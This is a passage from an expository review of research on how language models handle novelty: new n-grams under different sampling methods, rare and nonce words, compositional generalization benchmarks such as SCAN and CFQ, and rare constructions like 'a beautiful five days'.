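These figures are for top-40 sampling, which chooses each token from the 40 most probable. This excludes many tokens that would have formed a new pair. With plain sampling, which uses the model's probabilities unchanged, the models produced more new sequences than people did at every length. The low rate of new pairs therefore comes from the sampling method, and the models' own probabilities are too high for new sequences.

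Merrill and colleagues found the reverse of the top-40 result in text generated by Pythia-12B, which produced more new short sequences than people did but fewer new long ones. Eight percent of its token pairs were new, compared with 5 percent in the documents written after the Pile. For ten-token sequences, the figures were 93 percent for Pythia and 98 percent for the documents.

Merrill and colleagues suggest that larger models and training sets may explain the disagreement. But they used plain sampling, while the earlier figures they cite come from a 2021 preprint of McCoy and colleagues' study, whose main counts all use top-40 sampling. The two studies also used different human text for comparison. These differences explain most of the disagreement.

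| Models and sampling method | Human text used for comparison | Short sequences from the models | Long sequences from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia models and GPT-2, top-40 sampling | held-out text from the same source | less novel | more novel |
| Wikipedia models and GPT-2, plain sampling | held-out text from the same source | more novel | more novel |
| Pythia-12B, plain sampling | held-out text from the Pile | more novel | more novel |
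| Pythia-12B, plain sampling | documents written after the Pile | more novel | less novel |

The two studies agree when they use plain sampling and held-out text from the same source. Merrill and colleagues also found that restricting Pythia to its more probable tokens made its short sequences less novel than held-out text, as in the top-40 results. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93 to 71 percent.

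The sampling method also affects the results of newer comparisons. *Interrupting the Loop* (2026) counts generated four-token sequences that are absent from the training corpus of OLMo-2, a later open model. A method that pushes generation away from probable tokens produced roughly twice as many of these sequences as min-p sampling, which drops tokens much less probable than the top choice. The comparison used three prompts with five runs each, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

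In every comparison that used plain sampling, the models produced too many new short sequences. This fits LeBrun and colleagues' finding that networks give too much probability to strings that rarely or never occur in a language. Many of the extra sequences are probably mistakes, since plain sampling tends to produce incoherent text, which is why McCoy and colleagues chose top-40 sampling for their main results.

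Whether models copy too many long sequences depends on which text they are expected to match. Pythia's longest match averaged 6.2 tokens, compared with 4.7 for the later documents and 29.9 for the Pile's held-out text, duplicates included. A model that reproduced the Pile's frequencies exactly would copy about as much as the held-out text, so Pythia copies too little by that standard, though it copies more than the later documents do. Part of the excess over the later documents is boilerplate, since many of the copied passages are software licences and standard code.

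Models also copy frequent passages at the greatest length. McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-2 sometimes reproduced more than 1,000 consecutive words of its training text. Copied 100-word sequences occurred more than ten times on average in the training data, while a randomly chosen 100-word sequence typically occurred only once. One passage copied by all three models trained on Wikipedia occurs 56 times, in near-identical articles about an annual rowing race.

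Larger Pythia models copied more, with the average match rising from 4.2 tokens at 70 million parameters to 6.2 at 12 billion. The four sizes of GPT-2 showed no consistent trend.

### Whether the new sequences are any good

Random tokens would be more novel than any competent writer's text. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) therefore scores text from OLMo and Pythia models by the harmonic mean of its originality and quality, which is low if either is low. For example, a text with an originality of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5.

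*Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) examines how well novelty predicts people's judgments of creativity. It measures an expression's novelty by its perplexity under a counting model built from the training text of OLMo (2.6 trillion tokens) or OLMo-2 (4.2 trillion). The model predicts each token from the longest sequence of tokens immediately before it that occurs in the corpus. Its formula includes no smoothing, so without some correction it cannot rank expressions by novelty if they contain a token with a count of zero.

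McCoy and colleagues checked whether the new material in their models' text was well formed. They used automatic parsers to compare sentence structures with those in the training text and estimated the parsers' error rates by hand. About 83 percent of the sentences generated by Transformer-XL, one of the Wikipedia models, had a structure found in no training sentence, compared with 82 percent of the human sentences. (The preprint gave 74 percent for Transformer-XL.) New pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, were much less common. They made up about 7 to 8 percent of such pairs in the Wikipedia models' text and 13 percent in the human text. All these results use top-40 sampling, which may account for some of that difference.

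GPT-2 can also build new words from familiar parts. McCoy and colleagues judged 96 percent of its new words to be well formed, compared with 99 percent of those in human text. It correctly formed the plural "Brazilianisms" but also produced the incorrect plural "SQLes". GPT-2 used 94 percent of its new words grammatically, compared with 97 percent for people, and its verbs agreed with new plural nouns in 25 of 26 cases.

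GPT-2 had more difficulty with meaning. About 12 percent of its new words were clearly or probably unsuitable for their context, compared with 0.3 percent in human text. In one passage, it called "Brazilianism" an old school English term. GPT-2 could give a new word a reasonable probability based on its form and grammar even when the word did not make sense.

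## Rare and invented words in ordinary grammar

Researchers test whether a model's grammar depends on familiar vocabulary by putting rare or invented words into ordinary sentences and checking whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the grammatical version. A present-tense English verb takes an "-s" whether its subject is "the dog" or "the samovar", so a model that has learned this rule should apply it to both.

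### Agreement in sentences that make no sense

A network can predict the right verb form without having learned any grammar. In "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark", it may predict "bark" because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, removed such clues by testing LSTMs on nonce sentences, which are grammatical but meaningless. They trained the networks on about 80 million words of Wikipedia in each of four languages. They collected real sentences in which two words at least four positions apart must agree in number, and replaced every content word with a random word of the same type and form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". A network was correct if it gave "finds" a higher probability than "find".

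The table shows the percentage of correct choices, where guessing would give 50. The counting model uses sequences of five words with Kneser-Ney smoothing.

| Language | LSTM, original | LSTM, nonce | Counting model, original | Counting model, nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 63.4 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 73.5 | 56.8 |

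The LSTMs lost between 6.6 and 13.9 points on the nonce sentences but stayed well above chance. Native Italian speakers who chose between the same pairs of forms did only a little better than the networks. In the nonce sentences, neither form was ever the network's most probable next word, because frequent and plausible words ranked higher.

The English result is less reliable than the others because it rests on 41 original sentences of two kinds, and accuracy changed in opposite directions on the two. The average loss was 6.9 points, but accuracy fell by 21 points, from 89.6 to 68.7 percent, on the classic agreement problem, where a clause separates the subject from its verb. Accuracy rose from 67.5 to 82.5 percent on sentences that joined two verbs, probably because some of the originals were ambiguous. For example, both "need" and "needs" can follow "if you have any questions or".

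Some of the nonce sentences also break a grammatical rule that the test was not meant to measure. "Stay" does not normally take an object, so "it stays the shuttle" is grammatically odd as well as nonsensical. The random replacement did not control how rare the new words were, either.

### Replacing common words with rare ones

White and Arase controlled word frequency by rebuilding BLiMP, a standard collection of minimal pairs covering 67 grammatical contrasts in English. For each contrast, they generated 1,000 pairs in each of their three frequency bands. They changed only nouns, verbs and adjectives, not names or function words such as "the". They tested seven base models of up to 72 billion parameters, which have learned only to predict text.

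The log probability of the acceptable sentences fell by an average of 2.58 per word between the most common words and the rarest, which makes each word about a thirteenth as probable. Contrastive accuracy fell only slightly, from an average of 77.5 percent in the common band to 76.0 percent in the rarest, and individual models lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points. Larger models did not consistently lose less accuracy. Qwen2.5 lost 1.6 points at 72 billion parameters and 0.6 at 7 billion.

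A language model can assign much lower probability to sentences with rare words and still rate the grammatical version as more probable than the ungrammatical one. In this example, the common pair is "Victoria finds this book" and "Victoria finds these book", and the rare pair is "Victoria burnishes this samovar" and "Victoria burnishes these samovar". The losses below are invented, but their totals roughly match the averages in the study.

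| Word | Common, acceptable | Common, unacceptable | Rare, acceptable | Rare, unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Victoria" | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| "finds" or "burnishes" | 6.0 | 6.0 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| "this" or "these" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| "book" or "samovar" | 4.0 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Total | 22.0 | 24.7 | 32.5 | 35.1 |

Switching to rare words adds 10.5 to the loss of the acceptable sentence, which makes it about 36,000 times less probable. The loss of the unacceptable sentence rises by almost the same amount, because it contains the same rare words. The gap between the two losses shrinks only from 2.7 to 2.6, so the model still assigns the acceptable sentence about 13 times the probability of the unacceptable one.

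The fall in probability is also about as large as it should be, given how rare the words are. The sentences have about 7.9 words each, of which about 3.4 come from the frequency bands, so a fall of 2.58 per word is a fall of about 6 per replaced word. A predictor that used only word frequencies would lose 2.3 for every Zipf point, so it would lose 6 over 2.6 points. The median words of the top and bottom bands are 2.2 points apart, and the extremes that White and Arase compared are further apart than that. The calculation is crude because a real model also uses context, but it gives no sign that the models penalize rare words more than they should.

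Sentences with rare words also contain more unfamiliar word combinations. White and Arase extracted pairs of grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its object, and looked them up in a large corpus of American English. The share of pairs that never occurred in the corpus rose from 17.7 percent in the common band to 86.3 percent in the rarest. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, so the models' grammatical preferences can hardly depend on having seen the particular words together. Familiar combinations help a little. Among sentences testing the same contrast in the same band, accuracy was 78.0 percent for the quarter with the most familiar combinations and 75.8 percent for the quarter with the least familiar.

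Tokenization does not explain the decline either. Models split rare words into more pieces, so the average acceptable sentence grew from 9.7 to 14.0 tokens. But when White and Arase compared only common and rare pairs of nearly equal token length, the average decline was 2.4 points, larger than before.

### Grammar that depends on the particular word

Accuracy declines only slightly on average, but it falls sharply on some contrasts and rises on others. White and Arase measured accuracy both by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences and by asking the models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable, then comparing the probabilities of "Yes". The second method excludes the smallest model, which answered almost at random. The table gives accuracy in the common band and in the rarest one, with examples from the two rarer bands.

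| What the model must know | Example | Comparing sentences | Asking yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which verbs have a passive | These enterprisers were lugged (not "lolled") by the gasman | 80.4 to 65.8 | 91.4 to 76.2 |
| Which verbs can omit their object | Shysters thieve (not "chasten") | 67.3 to 64.6 | 87.0 to 72.6 |
| The gender of a noun | Every opa isn't slicing himself (not "itself") | 97.4 to 90.1 | 97.9 to 89.4 |
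| Which nouns denote living things | This shamash (not "Every epigraph") exhorts the chartists | 70.9 to 63.7 | 82.2 to 76.8 |
| That "these" needs a plural noun | This taxonomy alters these (not "this") dealerships | 92.5 to 93.2 | 92.8 to 93.1 |
| That a verb agrees with its own subject, not a closer noun | A yokel that nationalizes the maskers chafes (not "chafe") | 66.3 to 74.7 | 82.3 to 87.3 |

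The models lost accuracy where the answer depends on a fact about one word. "Lugged" and "lolled" have the same ending, so the ending doesn't show that people lug things but do not loll them. A model has to learn this from sentences containing the verb, and rare verbs appear in few sentences. Agreement is different because the "-s" on "dealerships" marks it as plural, which a model can use even if it has learned little else about the word.

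Rare words can even make agreement easier by removing familiar but misleading word sequences. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has incorporated some takeovers", the wrong form "have" would produce the natural sequence "sergeants have". The rare version has "zombis" instead of "sergeants", and "zombis have" is much less familiar. A distracting noun inside a relative clause lowered accuracy by 24.3 points with common words and by 17.1 with the rarest.

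People also struggle with the difficult pairs. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 contrasts, including eight that White and Arase chose because the models' performance had declined on them. On those eight, the speakers could not decide in 15.6 percent of cases with common words and 32.5 percent with the rarest. When they did choose, their accuracy fell from 97.7 to 87.7 percent. Unknown words accounted for over half of the undecided cases in the rarest band. On three contrasts where the models had been stable, the speakers' accuracy stayed at about 98 percent.

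This makes the models' decline look less like a failure of grammar. On the same eight contrasts, their yes-or-no accuracy fell by 6.7 points. It fell by only 4.2 points when White and Arase kept just the pairs on which at least two speakers had chosen the intended answer, so unclear test sentences may account for more than a third of the decline. The rest is better described as missing knowledge of particular words, although the comparison is rough because each band contained different sentences.

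Results also depend on how researchers test a model, especially one trained to follow instructions. The instruction-trained version of Gemma-4 31B was correct 58.9 percent of the time when White and Arase compared sentence probabilities, but 88.3 percent of the time when they asked it yes-or-no questions. Judged by probabilities alone, the model would have seemed to know almost no grammar.

### Words that occur only a few times in training

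A word can be rare in English and still occur many times in a large training corpus. Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) therefore built the tests in *LongTail-Swap* from the training text, so that they could study words a model had seen only once or twice. They used two collections made for research on learning from child-sized amounts of language, one of 10 million words and one of 100 million. Both mix Wikipedia, children's stories, film subtitles and speech addressed to children. The researchers trained eight kinds of small network separately on each collection, producing 16 models of roughly 125 to 150 million parameters.

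For the test of meaning, they grouped words by frequency, from those that occur once to those that occur at least 512 times. They had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, write a sentence for each selected word. Then they paired sentences whose selected words had the same part of speech and similar frequencies, and swapped those words. In their toy example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". Because each word appears in both a correct and an incorrect sentence, a model gains little from preferring the more frequent word.

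Some words occur so rarely that the training text may not reveal what they mean. Algayres and colleagues gave Llama a training sentence in which an invented word replaced the rare one, such as "The blick slept peacefully on the windowsill". They then asked which sentence used the word correctly, "The blick is sleeping on the mat" or "The blick is sailing on the sea". They kept a set of sentences only if Llama answered correctly for both target words and with the options in either order. The small models' failures on the sentences that were kept are therefore not simply due to missing evidence. However, Llama has learned far more about sleeping and sailing than a network trained on 10 million words.

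Two further tests swap one form of a word for another. One contrasts "He couldn't sleep last night" with "He couldn't sleeping last night", and the other "The strategist analyzes" with "The strategists analyzes". Both tests also include forms that never occur in the training text, although a related form does. The table shows the models' average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most frequent group to the rarest.

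| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 31.9 | 29.1 |
| Word forms | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Agreement | 12.6 | 7.9 |

Models still scored above chance on words they had seen only once. The choice of network mattered much more for rare words. Among the models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst scores on the test of meaning was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent.

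Models trained on more text did better on words with the same low count. This is surprising because a word that occurs four times in 100 million words is proportionally ten times as rare as one that occurs four times in 10 million. Algayres and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus helps a model make better use of context. A model that has already learned "peacefully" and "windowsill" well can learn more from the one sentence that mentions a blick. The larger corpus may also help because the model processes the rest of the test sentence better. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and the two corpora also had different test sentences.

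More text did not always help. In a separate experiment with networks that treat each whole word as one token, those trained on 100 million words scored at chance on the meaning of words they had seen once, while those trained on 10 million scored above chance. Algayres and colleagues think a network of fixed size may forget such words as it learns from more text.

The same experiments support the idea that networks handle agreement in rare words better when they can see the words' endings. Networks that read individual letters did best on word forms and agreement, and their accuracy on both fell only slightly with rare words. These networks can learn "-s" and "-ed" separately from the words they attach to. Networks with larger tokens generally did better on meaning.

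Algayres and colleagues tried placing a training sentence containing the rare word before the test sentence. This raised the models' accuracy on the meaning of words seen one to seven times by about 5 points on average, but lowered it for more frequent words.

### Why the two tests disagree

The small models lost up to 32 points on rare words and the large ones fewer than 3, mainly because "rare" means something different in each test. The median word in White and Arase's rarest band has a Zipf frequency of 1.85, or about 71 occurrences per billion words. A typical text of 10 million words would contain it less than once, and one of 100 million words about seven times. A trillion words would contain it about 71,000 times, more than a hundred times the threshold for Algayres and colleagues' most frequent group. Developers train large models on trillions of words, so the rarest words in White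 and Arase's test are probably familiar to those models by Algayres and colleagues' standard.

The tests also require different knowledge. The largest loss in Algayres and colleagues' tests was on meaning, which White and Arase mostly did not test. When White and Arase's contrasts required facts about a particular verb, the large models lost as much as 15 points. The average loss across their contrasts is small partly because many of them depend on endings and function words.

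Differences in content cannot fully explain the results, since the small models lost 8 to 13 points even on agreement, where the large models became slightly more accurate with rare words. The large models have more parameters and more training text, so this comparison does not show which of the two matters. Algayres and colleagues kept model size roughly constant and still found smaller losses with more text, so the amount of text is at least part of the explanation.

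### Invented vocabulary

Invented words are the extreme case of rare words. Ordinary training text cannot supply their meaning, so the model has to work it out from the sentence or from instructions.

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, replaced most or all content words in a text with nonsense, kept the function words, word order and endings such as "-ing", and asked chat models to translate it into English. One model turned "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" into "He dragged a spare chair". To rule out memorized passages, they also used a sports report published on the day of the test. In the nonsense version, a player had "dwoiseed 88 plonges for 884 spelchs". The numbers and the sentence frame were enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify American football and correctly translate this as 88 receptions for 884 yards.

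The model also named the wrong teams, but the nonsense text contained nothing to identify the right ones. A more revealing error was that it missed a contrast. In the original, the writer praised the player's latest season but warned readers not to forget the seven mediocre years before it. Gemini recovered the topic and structure but translated those years as "steady growth", even though the contrast in the sentence implies that they were worse.

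Restoring a single real word can make a model's translation of disguised text much more accurate. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave OpenAI's o3 a disguised forum post asking whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. Its first translation correctly described a shopper trying to find out whether a food is safe, but got many details wrong. When they restored the word "Netherlands", the translation came close to the original, except that the meat was beef instead of pork. These are chosen examples without success rates, so they show that models can translate such text but not how reliably.

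Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested whether models can follow written rules for a fictional language when those rules conflict with familiar patterns. They ran five model configurations 50 times on each rule and gave no examples of correct output. For one rule, the models had to write a story in a language built from letter pairs rare in English. As a control, the researchers listed the same pairs in a prompt for an ordinary English story. In GPT-4o's output, the median share of rare letter pairs was 57 percent for the new language and 0.2 percent for the control, so GPT-4o did not use the pairs merely because they appeared in the prompt. The Llama base model produced almost no rare pairs in either case, and the difference between the two was not statistically reliable.

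The translation tasks were harder. In one of them, the correct answer shared no characters with the prompt. Some models gave exactly the right answer, while others did no better than random strings. Zimmerman and colleagues also searched eight training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one, in unrelated contexts, so memorization is unlikely to explain the correct answers. But the bar for success was low, since an output only had to resemble the answer more than a random string did. The study is good evidence against the claim that models only reuse surface patterns, but it had no equivalent translation task in familiar language, so it does not measure how much unfamiliar vocabulary reduces accuracy.

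The weak result for the Llama base model resembles an observation in *Large language models have learned to use language* (Lupyan, 2025). In preliminary tests, base models could write implausible sentences, such as one about a cat barking at a dog, but struggled to write meaningless ones. GPT-5, which has had further training, wrote sentences such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins", and people rated its attempts about as meaningless as those of other people. Lupyan calls this comparison informal, and a small test could miss a real difference. A base model's difficulty with this task may not reflect poor grammar, because it is trained to predict what people are likely to write, and people seldom write meaningless sentences.

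## Unfamiliar sentence structures and new combinations

A sentence can be unfamiliar even when all its words are common. Most of the human-written sentences in McCoy and colleagues' study had a grammatical structure missing from the training text. Some unfamiliar sentences combine known parts in a new way. For example, "jump twice" is new to a learner who has seen only "jump" and "run twice". Others use a rare construction, such as "a beautiful five days", where "a" introduces a plural noun.

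### Known words in new combinations

*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced an artificial language called SCAN to test models on new combinations. It has 13 words that form 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Twice" and "thrice" repeat an action, "opposite right" puts two right turns before the action, and "around left" means turning left and then doing the action, four times. "Jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" therefore requires 16 actions for the first half and 9 for the second.

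Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time and then write out the actions. They divided the commands between training and test sets in four ways. The table shows the accuracy of the best network on each test set.

| Division of the commands | A training command | A test command | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | jump opposite right after turn opposite right | jump opposite right after walk around right thrice | 99.8% |
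| Up to 22 actions in training, 24 or more in the test | jump around left twice | jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" appears only on its own in training | turn left | jump right and turn left twice | 90.3% |
| "Jump" appears only on its own in training | jump | jump twice | 1.2% |

One network reached about 93 percent accuracy on a random test set after training on only 4 percent of the commands. But the random split still left every word in many training combinations, whereas in the "jump" test, that word appeared in none.

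The 1.2 percent for "jump" is consistent with Cho's "three groups" example, which illustrated that a network can extend a pattern to a word only if training has linked that word to others. Lake and Baroni compared the networks' internal vectors for different commands using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look", while the closest match for "jump" had a similarity of only 0.15. The networks did much better on "turn left" because the left-turn action also appears in the output for commands such as "walk left", so they had seen it in many contexts.

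This makes the "jump" test harsh, since a network had little reason to treat jumping like running. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. In a follow-up, Lake and Baroni partly addressed the lack of evidence by adding a few combined commands with "jump" to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 38.3 percent with 8 examples, 77.8 percent with 16 and 88.4 percent with 32, though a learner that had worked out what "twice" does would hardly need that many.

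The errors also don't look like occasional slips by a learner that has a rule. In one run of the "turn left" test, the network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". All 45 of its errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that convolutional networks, which process neighbouring words together, later did better on SCAN but also made unsystematic errors.

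The networks failed on long sequences partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best network to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8 to 60.2 percent.

### Measuring how new the combinations are

Each of these divisions isolates one difficulty that the researchers chose by hand. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a measure that applies to any division of data generated by a known set of rules. They call the rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. A good division should have the same atoms in similar proportions in the training and test sets, but different compounds.

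Compound divergence measures how far the compounds differ:

D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

Here p is a compound's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over all compounds. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. Because the exponent on p is small, whether a compound occurs in training matters much more than how often. The value of p^0.1 is 0.63 for a compound that makes up 1 percent of the training set and 0 for one that never occurs in it. For atoms, both exponents are 0.5.

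The table covers four types of question, which combine "who" or "did" with "direct" or "produce". For three invented divisions, it gives the share of each type in the training set and then in the test set.

| Question | Division A | Division B | Division C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed this film? | 45%, 5% | 50%, 25% | 50%, 0% |
| Who produced this film? | 5%, 45% | 0%, 25% | 0%, 50% |
| Did Nolan direct this film? | 5%, 45% | 0%, 25% | 0%, 50% |
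| Did Nolan produce this film? | 45%, 5% | 50%, 25% | 50%, 0% |
| Compound divergence | 0.15 | 0.46 | 1 |

In every division, "who", "did", "direct" and "produce" each occur in half of the training questions and half of the test questions, so atom divergence is zero. In division A, the first row contributes 0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9, or 0.062, and the second contributes 0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9, or 0.361. The other two rows repeat these values, so the sum is about 0.85 and the divergence is 0.15. The divergence is low because all four question types occur in training, even though the types that are common in training are rare in the test set and the rare ones are common. In division B, half of the test questions belong to types that don't occur in training, and the divergence is three times as high.

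Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films and the people who made them, generated from 443 rules. They trained three types of network to translate the questions into database queries, using about 96,000 questions for each. Accuracy was 97 to 99 percent when they divided the questions into training and test sets at random. It fell to between 15 and 19 percent when they chose the sets to make compound divergence as high as possible, about 0.7, while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. The full calculation of compound divergence also gives less weight to compounds that nearly always occur inside a larger one, to avoid counting them twice.

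They also tested divisions in between. Accuracy declined as divergence rose, and divergence explained 81 to 88 percent of the variation in accuracy. The difference in length between training and test examples explained only 11 to 22 percent. When they divided the SCAN commands in the same way, accuracy stayed close to 100 percent up to a divergence of about 0.2 and fell to between 1 and 6 percent at the maximum. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the decline on CFQ also appears in networks designed specifically to combine known parts.

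Divergence predicts accuracy less exactly than those percentages suggest. Keysers and colleagues divided CFQ in three ways, all with nearly the same maximum divergence (0.69 to 0.71). The networks scored 29 to 37 percent on one division, so they must have averaged only about 10 percent on the other two. Accuracy evidently depends on which combinations are missing as well as how many.

Every network failed the question "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", where M0 and M1 stand for films. The correct query has five conditions: that the person is male, edited M0, edited M1, directed M0 and directed M1. One network's query left out the condition that the person edited M1. The networks had trained on 1,432 questions of this form with two joined verbs and 909 with two joined names, but none with both.

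### New phrases in ordinary sentences

SCAN and CFQ are artificial, so such failures might not occur in normal language. Li, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *On Compositional Generalization of Neural Machine Translation*, tested for them in English-to-Chinese translation. Their dataset, CoGnition, contains 216,246 simple sentences from short stories that use only 2,000 common words. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on most of these sentences. Then they built 2,160 phrases from familiar words, such as "saw the dirty car he liked", and put each phrase into five sentence frames from the training set.

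Expert translators judged whether the network had translated the phrase itself correctly. The network was wrong in 27.3 percent of cases, and it mistranslated 61.6 percent of the phrases in at least one of their five sentences. If success depended only on the phrase, these two figures would be equal. If errors were random, the network would mistranslate about 80 percent of the phrases at least once. The actual figure of 61.6 percent lies between 27.3 and 80 percent, so the network often translated a phrase correctly in one sentence and incorrectly in another.

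Standard translation scores can stay high despite these errors. The network translated "peanut butter on the ball" as "peanut butter on the field", and the sentence still scored 61.4 on BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference. Ordinary held-out sentences averaged 69.6.

Li and colleagues also compared phrases by how often they occurred in training. The network's error rate was zero on phrases that occurred more than 10 times, 5.0 percent on those that occurred 1 to 10 times and 27.5 percent on new ones. This is limited evidence that novelty causes the errors, because only 0.93 percent of the phrases, about 20, occurred in training at all. Those phrases were also probably short, and the error rate rose with length, from 4.5 percent for a determiner and a noun, such as "the waiter", to 36.6 percent for the longest phrases.

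The grammar of the new phrases also affected the error rate. Adding an adjective raised it by 2.7 points, while adding a modifier after the noun, such as "he liked", raised it by 19.8 points. Chinese puts such modifiers before the noun, so the network had to reorder the words. The new phrases were hardest when the network could not translate them piece by piece from left to right.

These scores come from networks that learned a single task from a small dataset between 2017 and 2021, so they should not be read as scores for current models. Later benchmarks test new words in known structures separately from new structures. *Evaluating Structural Generalization in Neural Machine Translation* (2024) cites Kim and Linzen's 2020 finding that new structures are harder, and presents SGET, a translation benchmark that tests both.

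Testing a large pretrained model on SCAN, CFQ or CoGnition would also measure something different. All three datasets are public, so a web-trained model's training data may include them, and it certainly includes "jump twice" or something like it. Researchers can be sure which combinations are new to a small network trained from scratch, because they chose all of its training data. Zimmerman and colleagues' fictional languages avoid part of this problem, but their prompts stated the rules, whereas Lake and Baroni's networks had to infer them from examples.

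### Learning a construction from its relatives

Researchers can test a model on a structure it has never seen by removing that structure from the training text. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases such as "a beautiful five days". They trained small transformers on 100 million words of text. A search found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02 percent of the utterances, and they trained other networks without these instances.

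The test compared a correct phrase with four damaged versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A network passed only if it scored the correct phrase above all four. Misra and Mahowald could not simply compare probabilities, because shorter phrases and phrases with common words would have an advantage. They therefore calculated

score = (log p − log u) / length

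where p is the network's probability for the phrase in context and u is the probability based on word frequencies alone. Suppose log p is −20 and log u is −32 for the four-word phrase, which gives 12/4, or 3. If "a beautiful days" has −18 and −25, its score is 7/3, or 2.3. The correct phrase wins despite being less probable.

Networks that had seen the construction passed about 70 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for networks that had not. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 percent, the probability of winning four coin tosses in a row. This is too low, because the same correct phrase is in all four comparisons. If the five scores fell in random order, the correct phrase would score highest 20 percent of the time. Even 47 percent is far above that, and models that counted sequences of two or four words scored zero.

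The search could have missed a few instances, so Misra and Mahowald also tested an order that English does not have. They changed every instance they had found to the pattern "five beautiful a days" and trained networks on the resulting text. The networks saw this pattern more than 2,000 times but passed only 37 percent of tests on it, compared with 43 percent on the real pattern, which they had apparently never seen. When Misra and Mahowald changed only 300 instances to an invented order, the results hardly differed. A few missed instances are therefore unlikely to explain the 47 percent.

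The networks had instead learned a set of more common, related constructions. Misra and Mahowald removed these from the training data one group at a time, along with the construction itself, and measured how far the networks' score on that construction fell.

| Related pattern removed | Effect on the score for "a beautiful five days" |
|---|---|
| "the beautiful five days" | almost none |
| "a few days" | large fall |
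| "five miles is a long way" | large fall |
| the tendency of "a" to precede adjectives more often than numbers | large fall |

Removing the same amount of random text lowered the score less. The last row is the least interesting because the score also fell for a model that counted four-word sequences. This suggests that the networks succeeded partly by learning which sort of word tends to follow "a". But removing phrases like "a few days" and "five miles is a long way" had little effect on the counting model. Both phrases treat a plural quantity as a single unit, as "a beautiful five days" does, so the networks seem to have learned something more abstract than word order.

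Training on the construction itself still helped most. Removing related constructions made much less difference when the construction stayed in the training text. Misra and Mahowald also divided the instances into two halves of 1,224, one with a wide range of words in the construction and one with a narrow range. The networks generally gave new instances higher scores after training on the varied half.

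GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B scored 78 and 83 percent on the same test. These models are larger and were trained on far more text, but the construction was not removed from that text, so their scores could reflect familiarity with the phrase rather than generalization. The small networks give better evidence about generalization, but only for the form of a single English construction. The tests do not measure whether a network interprets "a beautiful five days" as a pleasant stretch of time.

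### Form before meaning

*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the meaning as well as the form of four expressions that compare two things on a scale. "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the huge rock is harder to lift. The table shows how often each expression occurs per billion tokens in the Pile, in the training text of the open model Olmo 3 and in COCA, a corpus of American English. Its last column gives the share of 100 sampled COCA examples that were the construction being tested. "Much less", for instance, also occurs in phrases such as "much less expensive".

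| Expression | The Pile | Olmo 3 | COCA | Genuine examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| let alone | 2,874 | 4,261 | 8,631 | 100% |
| much less | 5,521 | 8,671 | 13,184 | 44% |
| not to mention | 2,183 | 3,862 | 8,803 | 38% |
| never mind | 796 | 807 | 2,974 | 31% |

These expressions are rare, but at that rate "let alone" still occurs about 960,000 times in the whole Pile. The study therefore tests whether models learn an uncommon construction from many examples, while Misra and Mahowald's study tests whether they can learn one without seeing any examples of it.

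To test meaning, Scivetti and colleagues followed each sentence with either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder". A model might assign a lower loss to "easier" just from general knowledge about rocks, so they repeated the test with "or" in place of "let alone". Suppose that after "or" the loss is 7.6 for "easier" and 8.8 for "harder", a gap of 1.2. If "let alone" widens the gap to 1.5, the answer counts as correct because the losses shifted in the right direction. The size of the shift does not matter, so a high score shows that a model responds to the expression reliably, though perhaps weakly.

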